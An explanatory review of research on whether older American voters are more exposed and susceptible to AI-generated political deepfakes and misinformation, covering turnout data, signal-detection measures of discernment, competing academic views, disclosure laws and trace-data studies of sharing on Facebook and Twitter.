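# Older Voters and AI-Generated Political Deception: Exposure, Susceptibility and What Protects Them

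## What synthetic political media is and how to measure vulnerability to it

Synthetic political media is video, audio or images about politics that someone has made or substantially altered with artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers both a generated skyline behind a candidate's slogan and a forged confession. Most public worry is about deepfakes, which show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Some laboratory studies also use the word for AI-made faces of people who do not exist, which tests a different skill. Convincing deepfakes have become cheap to make, and many people fear that older voters are the easiest to deceive with them. Whether they are right depends partly on what "easiest to deceive" means, because researchers use the idea to cover several different measures.

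### Deepfakes, cheap fakes and open parody

One of the best-known political deepfakes was audio only. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, some 5,000 Democrats received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*, a guide from AARP, the American membership organisation for people aged 50 and over, includes the case alongside simpler forgeries.

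A cheap fake is a misleading edit made with ordinary software, or simply an old picture posted as if it were new. One example is a doctored video that went viral in 2020 and made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, seem drunk. Cheap fakes are easily confused with deepfakes. AARP's discussion of cheap fakes includes two pictures of Donald Trump among smiling Black voters that came from an AI image generator, which makes them deepfakes. A voter who falls for either kind is equally misled, but the difference matters a lot for regulation. A disclosure law, which requires political media made with AI to be identified as such, doesn't cover the Pelosi video.

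Some AI content is not meant to be taken as a record of real events. During the 2026 campaign, a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity published an attack ad with an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. He wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" that mocks his views on transgender rights. The ad literally fits the definition of a deepfake, since Talarico never sang the song, but hardly anyone will believe that he did. The ad may still hurt him, but not by misleading voters about what happened. Totals of "AI ads" that combine such parodies with forged speeches are therefore a poor guide to how much deception there is.

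The term excludes several related problems because they work through text. Political operatives pay for "pink slime" sites that pose as local newspapers, and chatbots sometimes give the wrong polling place. Hyperpartisan news, which is heavily slanted but not outright false, is older than both. It matters here because researchers studying age and misinformation have often had to decide whether to count it as misinformation.

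Two remedies, labels and provenance metadata, aim to help people recognise fakes. A label is a notice, added by a platform or an advertiser, that content was made or altered with AI. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. Real recordings also need protection from false claims that they are fake. Claire Wardle, a communications scholar at Cornell University, gave AARP the example of a politician who is caught on a live microphone and claims the recording is a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend. It grows as the public becomes more suspicious of everything, so a campaign that only teaches people to doubt could make these denials more effective.

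### Why older voters matter

Older adults, meaning people aged 65 and over unless a study uses another cutoff, vote at a higher rate than any other age group. In the 2024 presidential election, 74.7% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with 70.0% of those aged 45 to 64, 60.2% of those aged 25 to 44 and 47.7% of those aged 18 to 24, according to Census Bureau data in USAFacts' *How does voter turnout in the US differ by state*. Turnout among all voting-age citizens was 65.3%, according to the Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025).

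These numbers are self-reported, and some people claim to have voted when they did not. Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* avoids that problem by checking respondents against official turnout records. The age gap there is, if anything, starker: 63% of those 65 and older voted in all three national elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024, compared with 16% of young adults who were old enough to vote in all three.

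Midterm elections widen the imbalance. Average turnout this century has been 47.8% in midterms against 63.8% in presidential years, and the people who drop out are disproportionately young. Voters over 50 made up 56% of the electorate in 2024 but 64% in the 2022 midterms, according to a Pew analysis in a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. (That cutoff is 50. The share aged 65 and over is of course smaller.)

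The available figures for the November 2026 midterms cover young voters rather than older ones. CIRCLE, a Tufts University research centre on young people's civic life, reports in *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* that voters under 30 cast 11% of the ballots. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters, put the share at about 1 in 10. CIRCLE's early estimate of turnout among under-30s is 27%, plus or minus two points, though the centre warns that such estimates can be too high. Official voter files will show the actual figures in 2027.

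Some US counties have a much older electorate than the country as a whole. According to the American Communities Project, which sorts counties into types, people aged 65 and over make up 34% of the electorate in the 396 counties it calls "Graying America" and 31% in those it calls "Aging Farmlands".

Because older people vote at higher rates, a deepfake that fooled the same proportion of 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds would affect more votes among the 70-year-olds, even though high turnout does not itself make people gullible. Older voters are also not a bloc whose votes are already settled. According to CIRCLE, those 65 and over favoured Democratic House candidates by 53% to 46% in 2026.

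Older Americans also encounter political content in different places from younger ones. They watch more television news, favour Facebook over TikTok and Instagram, and are more likely to keep a landline telephone. The channel affects how people can be deceived and how easily others can detect it. A television advertisement airs in public, where opponents and journalists can object to it. A Facebook post often arrives from a friend or relative, which lends it that person's credibility. A telephone call leaves no public trace and has no picture to inspect, and Wardle points out that poor sound quality on ordinary calls made the Biden imitation somewhat more plausible. How people perform in studies that use headlines or still photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how they would handle such a call.

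### Exposure, belief, sharing and votes

The claim that deepfakes endanger elections through their effect on older voters depends on four linked claims, and people in public debate tend to treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

The first thing to measure is exposure, meaning whether and how often a person sees a piece of content. The best evidence is trace data, or records of what people did online, because few people can accurately recall what they scrolled past. Production figures don't measure exposure, because most files online reach almost nobody. For example, AARP cites an estimate by the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike that deepfake content rose from about 500,000 items in 2023 to more than 8 million in 2025, but this counts items rather than views and isn't limited to politics.

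The next step is belief, and susceptibility is how likely a person is to believe false content once they have seen it. Researchers usually measure it by showing people a mix of true and false items and asking which is which. Sharing is separate from belief, because people also pass on things that amuse them or flatter their side, sometimes without considering whether they are true. The last step, a change in attitude or vote, is the hardest to observe. A committed Republican who believes a fake about a Democrat has probably not changed their vote, because they would not have voted for the Democrat anyway.

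An age gap at one stage of deception, such as exposure, does not imply a gap at the next. In a hypothetical campaign, an older voter sees ten political deepfakes and believes one in ten, while a younger voter sees five and believes one in five. The older voter has twice the exposure and half the susceptibility, so each ends up with one false belief. Ordinary misinformation may follow a similar pattern. Sultan, Tump and colleagues note in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024) that older adults visit more low-quality news sites and share more misinformation, yet judge headlines at least as well as younger adults.

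Some deceptions skip a link. The Talarico parody could change attitudes without anyone believing it. The Biden robocall was meant to keep his supporters at home, which did not require changing anyone's opinion of him. A study that measured only whether listeners thought less of the president would have missed the call's intended effect.

### Discernment and response bias

Researchers have studied belief more than any other link, but a crude measure of it can mislead badly. If a test contains only false headlines and older people reject more of them, they may be good at spotting falsehoods or they may reject everything, and the results don't show which. Sultan and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that used only false headlines.

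The standard remedy is signal detection theory. Applied to news, it assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of its truth. True items seem truer on average, but the impressions vary, so true and false items form two overlapping bell curves on the same scale. The reader sets a threshold on that scale and answers "true" to any item above it.

Two separate quantities follow from this picture. Discernment is the ability to tell true from false, or real from synthetic, and it corresponds to the distance between the curves. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item, and it corresponds to where the threshold sits. Researchers estimate both from two proportions. Let H be the share of true items that a reader calls true, and F the share of false items that the reader calls true. Then

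d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in units of standard deviation: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero means that the reader is guessing, and higher values mean better discernment. A c of zero means no lean either way. Positive values mean that the reader demands more before calling something true, and negative values mean that the reader is trusting. (Conventions vary. Sultan and colleagues report bias with the opposite sign, so in their results a negative number means more doubting.)

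Three invented readers show why it is worth the trouble.

| Reader | True items called true (H) | False items called true (F) | False items caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0.60 | 0.15 | 85% | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Clara | 0.55 | 0.18 | 82% | 1.04 | 0.39 |

For Anna, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. Their difference gives a d' of about 1.05, and minus half their sum gives a c of 0. For Bernard, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.15) is about −1.04, so d' is about 1.29 and c is about 0.39. His higher d' means he is more discerning than Anna, and his higher c means he is more doubting.

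Clara catches 82% of the false items, far more than Anna, and a test made up only of fakes would rank her close to Bernard. But her d' is practically the same as Anna's. She catches more fakes only because she says "false" more often, which also leads her to reject 45% of the true items. Researchers in this field can mistake this kind of suspicion for skill. Sultan and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which people caught more misinformation after an intervention only because they had become more suspicious of all news.

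How suspicion affects accuracy depends on how common fakes are. Nearly all experiments show equal numbers of true and false items, and in that mix Bernard gets 72.5% of his answers right and Anna gets 70%. In a news feed where one item in twenty is false, Anna still gets 70% right, but Bernard falls to about 61% because most items are true and he rejects two-fifths of the true ones. Although he is better at telling true items from false ones, whether he is less vulnerable than Anna depends on whether believing a fake does more harm than dismissing a real recording, which is a matter of judgment.

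The same tools work for deepfakes. H becomes the share of real videos that a viewer calls real, and F the share of synthetic ones that the viewer calls real.

The choice of test items also affects the results. Most people show some congeniality bias, judging claims that favour their own party as more accurate than claims that do not. In signal detection terms, they apply a stricter threshold to the other side's news than to their own side's. The communication researcher Ben Lyons argued in a June 2026 talk that this can distort comparisons between age groups, as Bruns reports in *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information* (2026). Surveys tend to balance false stories that help Democrats with false stories that help Republicans, whereas the actual supply of American misinformation leans right. An older Republican who rejects every pro-Democratic falsehood in a balanced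 test may earn a good score that would not carry over to their own feed.

### Ageing and generation

Even a sound measurement of an age gap does not show what causes it. Suppose 70-year-olds in a 2026 survey recognise fewer deepfakes than 30-year-olds. The gap could be an effect of ageing, since eyesight, hearing and memory tend to decline, although accumulated knowledge of the world might help older people. It could also be an effect of generation, because people born in 1956 formed their habits when a film clip was good evidence that something had happened, and they came to the internet in middle age. A single survey cannot separate the two effects because respondents of the same age were also born within about a year of one another.

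Repeating the survey in 2036 helps only partly. Researchers could then compare that year's 70-year-olds with those in the first survey, and follow people born in 1956 to the age of 80. But deepfakes and everyone's experience of them will have changed in the meantime, and this third influence (a period effect) complicates both comparisons. Because age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth, a steady trend in any one of the three can be rewritten as a combination of trends in the other two. Analysts need an assumption from outside the data to choose between these explanations.

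Historical data can sometimes show whether a trait comes with age or belongs to a generation. Older Americans have been the most likely to vote for four decades, even as one generation of pensioners replaced another, which suggests that the turnout gap is related to stage of life. Their attachment to Facebook looks more generational, since today's 70-year-olds were about 50 when the site opened to the general public in 2006, and nothing about being 70 leads a person to Facebook. If susceptibility to deepfakes resembles turnout, today's 40-year-olds will become more susceptible as they get older, and the number of susceptible voters will rise as the population ages. If it resembles Facebook use, it will fade as people who grew up with edited images reach 65, and a training course designed for today's pensioners will soon be out of date.

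Sultan and colleagues caution that older people who volunteer for online experiments probably have better digital skills than others their age. A favourable result for the over-65s may therefore not extend to those who seldom go online and still answer the landline.

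## The main views on age and AI deception

Researchers disagree about whether older voters are easier to deceive with AI, and those who think so disagree about why. Psychologists who study ageing and fraud regard older people as a distinct at-risk group. Other researchers, mostly those who study political behaviour, attribute the age gap in misinformation to partisanship and news habits. Sceptics doubt that deepfakes fool people of any age much more than earlier kinds of falsehood do, and they worry more that voters will stop believing real evidence. These positions overlap, and some researchers have published findings that support a position other than their own.

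### Ageing as a risk

A common worry is that older voters won't recognize AI-generated deception. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, voiced it in May 2026 after a political action committee paid for an ad with AI-generated images of him checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. He said in The Washington Times (2026) that the people behind the ad were "hoping the older generation won't realize it's an AI-generated lie".

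Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study ageing and deception at the University of Florida, think he had a point. AI images tend to be smooth and polished, which makes them easy for the brain to process, and people can mistake that ease for authenticity. "The simpler the information, the easier it is on the aging brain," Ebner told the newspaper. They add that people have a truth bias, an instinct to assume that what they see is real. They think this bias strengthens with age and with repetition, and campaigns run the same ad again and again.

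Much of the theory about age and AI deception comes from research on scams. In *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, Ebner, Pehlivanoglu and Shoenfelt (2023) argue that processing speed and working memory decline with age while intuition holds up fairly well, so older people rely more on quick impressions. They also cite brain imaging in which the insula, a region that combines bodily signals with outside cues, responded less in older adults to signs of untrustworthiness, which they interpret as "reduced sensitivity to deceptive cues". If they are right, an older person looking at a forgery may not get the uneasy feeling that would prompt a second look.

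*When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026, with Ebner as senior author) extends the argument to AI-made faces. A generated face tends towards the average of the faces in the generator's training data, so it feels familiar although nobody has seen it. Older people rely more on familiarity and more often miss small alterations to a scene, so the authors expected them to find such faces especially convincing. Their experiment supported this prediction.

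Another argument that older people are more vulnerable is that many don't know the technology exists, so they don't look for forgeries made with it. Washburn and colleagues cite a survey by iProov, a company that sells identity checks, in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. This ignorance is much easier to correct than a decline in working memory, and it isn't confined to older people. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times, nearly six in ten Americans were unsure what a deepfake was.

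Part of the risk may be generational, because trust in television may come from upbringing. Seth McLaughlin, the reporter who interviewed the Florida researchers, suggested in a video by Gerbo (2026) that people who grew up with a few television stations took a well-known newscaster's word "as gold".

Organisations for older people share the concern about AI deception of older voters, but they do not necessarily think older people are worse than anyone else at spotting fakes. AARP warns its members that the old giveaways, such as a hand with six fingers, have largely disappeared. But Hany Farid, the digital forensics specialist it consulted, said that people of all ages "move very fast on the internet".

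The Florida researchers qualify their case. They told The Washington Times that analytical or technically skilled older people can spot manipulated content. An earlier study led by Pehlivanoglu found greater susceptibility to false news only among the "oldest old", according to the University of Florida (2022). Washburn and colleagues concede that existing studies of deepfake video show no consistent link with age, but they say the studies were not designed to compare age groups and some included few older people.

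Political deepfakes also differ from scams because they show public figures whom older voters may have followed for decades, while a fraudulent email usually concerns something the recipient knows little about. That knowledge could protect older voters, or it could come with strong feelings about the politician that make them welcome an unflattering fake.

### Partisanship and news habits

Benjamin Lyons starts from the puzzle, noted by Sultan and colleagues, that older people engage with more misinformation than the young but judge headlines at least as well. If older people simply couldn't recognise falsehoods, they should do worse in surveys.

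Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024), in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to digital literacy and too little to political interest and party loyalty, both of which tend to grow over a lifetime. Their explanation centers on hyperpartisan news, which readers may enjoy even if they reject outright falsehoods. Many of the websites that researchers classify as dubious publish both, so visits to those sites may reflect a taste for one's own side's material more than an inability to spot lies. They also tested the rival explanation that older people lack skill. If that were the problem, training should help older people more than it helps the young, but they found no sign that it did.

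Lyons accepts that ageing changes how people think. In a 2025 lecture covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?*, he said that older adults rely more on prior knowledge to save mental effort. This should often help them, since they tend to know more about how news is produced. In politics, however, decades of partisanship have slanted what they know. "Older adults show a lot more congeniality bias," he said.

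Lyons has even found evidence for the Florida researchers' worry about repetition. In *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, Lyons (2023) found that having seen a headline before raised belief in it most among people over 60, especially when the headline was false. He also discusses what this means for political advertising aimed at older people.

In *The age of misinformation* (2026), marketing scholar Guilherme Ramos and psychologist Leaf Van Boven asked whether older people share more political misinformation because they are worse at telling true from false or because they prefer stories that suit their party. They found that older participants were no worse at telling true from false, and concluded that partisanship was the better explanation. Van Boven said in CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025)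 that older participants had "different standards of evaluating evidence" depending on whom it favoured.

The two teams differ over whose partisanship matters. Ramos and Van Boven found the pattern across parties in the United States and also in Brazil, which has about 30 parties. In the 2026 talk that Bruns reported, Lyons said that older Republicans drive the link between age and exposure to dubious content. Both could be right if older people in every party have the same bias but one side has far more false material that fits it. Lyons (2026) makes roughly this argument in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, and adds that older people's small, like-minded social networks encourage them to share such content.

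If partisanship is the cause, teaching people to spot fakes does not address their main motive for sharing them. Lyons and colleagues suggest drawing on research into reducing hostility between parties. Ramos advises people to stop unfriending those they disagree with. Neither team dismisses training altogether, and Van Boven claims only that discouraging partisan behaviour is "equally important".

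It is less certain how far the argument extends to deepfakes, because most of the evidence comes from written headlines. When asked about the Massie ad, Ramos told The Washington Times that AI makes false stories "more vivid" and could make people more likely to share those that fit their loyalties. An explanation based on party does not easily fit this ad, because it ran in a Republican primary, where party loyalty alone gave voters no reason to prefer one candidate. Loyalty to Donald Trump might have given them one, since the narrator accused Massie of betraying him.

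### Doubt about real evidence

Christopher Lucas, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, saw "little evidence that deepfake videos have a unique ability to fool voters", according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. His study with Barari and Munger, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people believed a fabricated scandal about as often in a deepfake video as in text or audio. People aged 65 and over were as good as younger people at detecting the fakes.

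Deepfakes can still do harm, since more than 40% of participants believed the invented scandal, but Lucas's point is that a fake headline was about as convincing. He also argues that the most dangerous-looking fakes lose some of their effect, because people find a clip less credible the more sensational its content.

However, a fake can mislead voters without saying anything scandalous enough to make them doubt it. AARP warns, for example, that someone could impersonate a local election official and announce that the polls have closed. A bigger problem is that Lucas and his co-authors ran their experiments in the autumn of 2020, and AI-generated video has improved enormously since. Fake videos that were no more convincing than text in 2020 may be more convincing now, and age groups that performed equally well then may no longer do so.

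In a talk summarised by Stanford Law School, Nathaniel Persily, a professor there, gives two possible reasons to fear synthetic media. It might be "uniquely persuasive", or it might reach audiences that other media do not. The experiments by Lucas and his co-authors address only persuasion. Even if a deepfake convinces no more viewers than a headline does, voters could see many more deepfakes because they are cheap to produce.

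In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), Persily says the greater danger is that bad actors can dismiss real evidence as another deepfake. In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, Persily (2025) calls the panic over AI "more of a democracy problem than the AI-created imagery itself". His argument is about voters in general. Lucas also worries that the existence of deepfakes "may discredit real media".

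In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, a commentary for Brookings, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report some evidence that politicians can gain support by claiming that a real scandal is fake. But these claims worked less well against video than against written reports, so the liar's dividend from deepfakes was, at least in 2024, smaller than Persily's warning might suggest.

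Researchers who study AI and news more broadly also doubt that AI has much effect on elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on results. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, argues that this influence is limited because political views are hard to change, every message competes for scarce attention, and AI gives the makers of misinformation only a limited advantage. Simon worries more about declining trust in institutions.

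But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that viewers who know a clip is synthetic may still be left with bad feelings about the person in it. The parody of Talarico could harm him in this way.

### The dispute over remedies

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that voters cannot protect themselves from forgeries with no visible flaws, while ad makers know how their ads were made. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, told AARP that the job "can't fall on voters alone" and that legislators should require labels or watermarks. Walker notes that many states already require disclosure in potentially deceptive ads. In October 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) put the number of known AI-made commercials at more than 200, and there was still no federal regulation.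 A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would go beyond disclosure and ban the knowing use of AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates to deceive voters or raise money. Gerbo reports that, as of May 2026, the bill had not moved since it was referred to committee the year before.

Disclosure helps only if people notice it and care. The Massie ad carried a small disclaimer. A deepfake of James Talarico from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee carried one in tiny letters that many voters might miss, according to The American Prospect (2026). A law can require larger type, but a more basic objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that technical markers fail if audiences ignore them or distrust the institutions behind them. Committed partisans may also share a video even after reading its label.

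Free-speech critics object to making disclosure compulsory. The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, even when it is false or mocking. A compulsory notice forces speakers to say something they would not have chosen to say, and it can spoil a parody. Critics also fear that those in power will use the rules against opponents. In New York, state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor for allegedly lacking the required label, and the Republican replied that it was satire. Supporters of disclosure can answer that anyone caught deceiving voters could also claim satire. Many states have looser rules for clearly satirical content, but someone still has to decide which content qualifies.

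Education raises no such constitutional problem. Lucas and his co-authors welcome technical solutions but think nothing can replace "an informed, digitally literate and reflective public". Ebner and colleagues want warnings tailored to older people, partly because different psychological tactics work on different age groups. They also favour repeated training in making decisions under uncertainty over lists of specific warning signs. That seems sensible if the signs keep disappearing, though the training takes far more effort than reading a leaflet.

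Others would put the duty on platforms. Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* points out that a fake needs distribution to have any effect, so demands on AI companies alone are not enough. Lyons's emphasis on the supply of misinformation also suggests a focus on platforms. Meta has moved in the opposite direction. AARP notes that in early 2025 the company said it would stop relying on outside fact-checkers and use notes written by users instead.

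### Where the views can be tested

The disagreement comes down to several questions that evidence can answer.

- **Do older voters see and share more of this material?** Lyons expects them to, because of their news habits and social networks, and expects the gap to be largest among Republicans. Ebner and Pehlivanoglu's theory mostly concerns what happens after someone has seen a fake.

- **Are older people worse at judging political claims?** A general truth bias would make them too trusting of stories that favour either party. Partisanship would make them trusting of their own side and suspicious of the other.

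- **Are they worse at recognising synthetic faces, voices and video?** This depends more on perception than on political knowledge, so older people could do well with headlines and badly with cloned voices. Lyons and Ebner could then both be right about the tasks they have studied. The results of Lucas and his co-authors suggest little or no age gap for video.

- **Do deepfakes change votes?** If people mainly believe fakes that suit their party, few votes should move in a general election. Primaries and attempts to keep people at home are harder cases, because party loyalty offers less protection there.

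- **Do laws, labels and training work?** A disclosure law has to survive in court and change what campaigns do. Labels have to reach the people who would otherwise be deceived, without making unlabelled fakes look genuine. Training has to improve discernment, and the improvement has to last until people vote.

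## Whether older adults see and share more political misinformation

Older Americans saw and shared more political misinformation than younger ones in the 2016 and 2020 elections, though most older people in these studies shared nothing false. The evidence is fairly strong because most of it is trace data, meaning records of what people did online. But it concerns articles, memes and links, and almost all of it predates convincing AI video.

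### Sharing on Facebook in 2016

*Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) found that people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake news articles as people under 30. This is the best-known figure on the subject, and journalists still use it, as Gerbo did in May 2026 in coverage of AI-generated campaign ads.

The researchers started with a YouGov survey of 3,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign. After the election, they asked respondents for temporary access to their Facebook profiles and obtained records for 1,191 people. They compared the links these people had posted with a list of 21 websites, mostly pro-Trump, that BuzzFeed News had identified as publishers of invented stories. Any article from those sites counted as fake news, even if it was true. The list excluded hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart.

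Only 8.5% of the sample had posted any such articles, and 63 of those 101 people had posted exactly one. *Who Was Most Likely to Share Fake News in 2016?* (2019), the researchers' Washington Post article about their results, reports that 11.3% of people over 65 had shared something from the listed sites, compared with 3% of those aged 18 to 29. By this measure, the oldest group was a little under four times as likely to share as the youngest, but nearly nine in ten of the oldest group shared nothing from those sites.

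The sevenfold figure compares the number of articles shared, not the number of people who shared them. Over-65s shared an average of 0.75 articles each, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. Because older people also differ from younger ones in politics and education, the researchers used a statistical model to hold constant ideology, education and the number of links a person posted, among other things. With these held constant, over-65s shared about 6.7 times as many articles as under-30s (e^1.9, where 1.9 is the model's estimated coefficient for over-65s).

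The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error of 0.75 gives a 95% confidence interval for b of roughly 0.43 to 3.37, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.5 to 29. When Guess and colleagues used a different list of sites, which the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had compiled from fact-checks, the multiplier fell to between three and four. "Several times as many" is therefore a safer summary than "seven times".

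The existence of a gap is much better established than its size. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for party, and a general tendency among older people to post more links did not explain it. Age did not predict the sharing of ordinary hard news. The main weakness is that about half of the Facebook users in the survey declined to provide their records.

The researchers also couldn't see anyone's news feed, so they couldn't tell whether older people shared more false articles because they were more willing to pass them on or because their friends posted more of them.

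### Exposure and "supersharers" on Twitter

Twitter data can partly separate those two possibilities. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched voter registration records to 16,442 active accounts. They sampled posts from August to early December 2016 by everyone those accounts followed. This measures potential exposure, since people don't read everything in their feeds. Among all but the heaviest users, fake news sources supplied about 1.2% of the political links in the average person's feed. If people saw 5% of the posts in their feeds, the average person would have seen about ten links to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign.

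On Twitter, older users had a higher proportion of fake news in their feeds whatever their politics, and age was one of the strongest predictors of that proportion. But once the researchers accounted for how much fake news reached people, how often they tweeted about politics and which side they leaned towards, older users were only slightly more likely to share any. Greater exposure may also explain part of the age gap in sharing on Facebook, although the two platforms attracted different people.

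Grinberg and colleagues excluded the most extreme users before making these age comparisons. Only 1% of accounts received 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1% did nearly 80% of the sharing. That 0.1% was about 16 people, too few to support any conclusion about age.

In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied a panel of 664,391 registered voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 "supersharers", or 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of the links to fake news that the panel shared. The supersharers' average age was 58, 17 years above the panel average. Among them, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans.

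Bots made up an estimated 7% of supersharers at most. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets, which anyone with enough spare time can post by hand. Of the voters in the panel, 5.2% followed at least one supersharer, and those followers got about a quarter of the fake news available to them from this tiny group.

The supersharers' average age was 58, so many were younger than 65. They were older than most Twitter users but were not mainly pensioners. Twitter has since become X and its users have changed, so a similar group may not have the same profile today.

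### Deceptive networks in the 2020 election

The fullest evidence on exposure comes from *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Earlier researchers had to infer what people saw, but this team worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and used its records of what appeared on users' screens. The Facebook data cover about 250 million American adults who used the site at least once between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021. A post counted as viewed if it was visible for more than a quarter of a second, so a view doesn't mean that anyone read it.

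The researchers studied 49 networks of accounts whose operators worked together and hid who they were. Meta had removed 13 of them for trying to manipulate public debate, including several from Russia and Iran. The other 36, mostly from the Balkans and South Asia, appeared to use politics to make money, usually by drawing people to outside websites.

These networks deceived people about who was posting, but their posts were not necessarily false. A fake profile can share an accurate news story, and the view counts include everything the networks posted. They also include nonpolitical posts, since politics and social issues made up only 65% of the Facebook posts from the manipulation networks and 32% of those from the profit-seeking ones.

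With that caveat, some 37 million people, or 15% of adult users, saw the networks' content on Facebook, and 3 million saw it on Instagram. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of everyone reached. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, ran the biggest and used fake profiles to pose as ordinary citizens from many backgrounds. Another was a group in Kosovo that took over a comedy page and posted memes and links to websites with material copied from Fox News. Both this group and the third network appeared to be after profit.

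Ordinary users did most of the distribution. Rally Forge's own accounts reached only 1.3 million people, while 13 million saw its posts because someone outside the network had reshared them. Only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw any of the networks' posts passed one on, or about 2 million people. The researchers also looked at an experiment in which Meta removed reshared posts from some volunteers' feeds. Those volunteers saw less from the networks, but they also used Facebook less. Too few had encountered the networks for the researchers to tell whether removing reshares reduced exposure by more than the drop in Facebook use would explain.

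Viewers of almost every network were older than Facebook users as a whole. Appel and colleagues present this in a chart for each network rather than as a single percentage, and they combine people aged 45 to 64 with those aged 65 and over. Together the two groups made up 42.5% of adult Facebook users, and those aged 65 and over made up 13.3%. It is safe to conclude that the networks' audience leaned towards people aged 45 and over, but the results don't include a figure for those aged 65 and over that is comparable to the sevenfold figure for sharing.

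The age pattern was similar whether people saw a post directly from a network or through somebody else's reshare, so resharing by older users' friends cannot fully explain it. Viewers were also more conservative, spent more time on Facebook, and were more likely to be among the fifth of users who saw the most content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers charted each of these traits separately, so older people may have seen more of the networks' posts partly because they spent more time on the site.

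Most viewers saw very few of the networks' posts. The average person reached on Facebook saw fewer than five in nearly eight months. Among survey participants who saw any in the 41 days before the election, these posts made up 0.3% of the political content they viewed, and 3% at the 99th percentile. Political posts were less than a tenth of what people saw on Facebook.

The 0.3% figure is weaker evidence about older viewers than about the rest, because only 7% of the survey participants were 65 or over, about half that group's share of Facebook users. Nor does a small share of content rule out harm, since a single well-timed post about a polling place could keep someone at home. But it is hard to believe that these networks dominated many people's view of the election. (Participants who saw posts from two of the profit-seeking networks were worse at telling true from false, but the difference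 largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for what those people were like beforehand. They warn against reading this as proof of an effect or of its absence.)

These findings all depend on Meta, which paid for the research, employs some of the authors and decided which networks to identify. The academics could not check whether Meta's records were complete. The data leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily, and networks that Meta never caught, so 37 million is probably an underestimate.

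### A small, very active minority

The same pattern appears outside politics and in somewhat newer data. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 1,059 American adults with about four weeks of their browsing and YouTube records from late 2023. According to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, the team identified 1,055 health-related web domains in those records and judged 78 to have low credibility. Only 13% of participants visited any of the 78, and those visits made up 3% of all health browsing.

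Older people had more exposure to dubious health sites, both because they look up more health information and because a larger share of their health browsing went to such sites. On YouTube, they watched less overall than younger people, but a larger share of what they watched came from low-credibility sources.

People who read low-credibility political news were also much more likely to see low-credibility health content, which suggests a general habit rather than a weakness for one topic. They rarely reached it through a search engine or social media. According to Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole*, most followed links from one untrustworthy site to another. By contrast, posts from the Facebook networks of 2020 mostly reached people who had not sought them out.

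Lyons told the university that "the age effect is way bigger for politics", because health misinformation is less entertaining and gives people no sense of being on a team. The health results therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the age gap for political misinformation.

He also said that most older adults don't visit such sites but "the outliers are concentrated among older adults". This concentration is hard to see in an average. The over-65s in the 2016 Facebook study shared an average of 0.75 fake news articles each, but about 89% of them shared none. If the other 11% account for the whole average, they averaged between six and seven articles each, and a few of them probably shared many more. One person in the full sample shared 50. In a hypothetical group of 200 older people, one person who shared 50 articles would raise the group's average by 0.25, which is about as many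 as the average 45-to-65-year-old shared.

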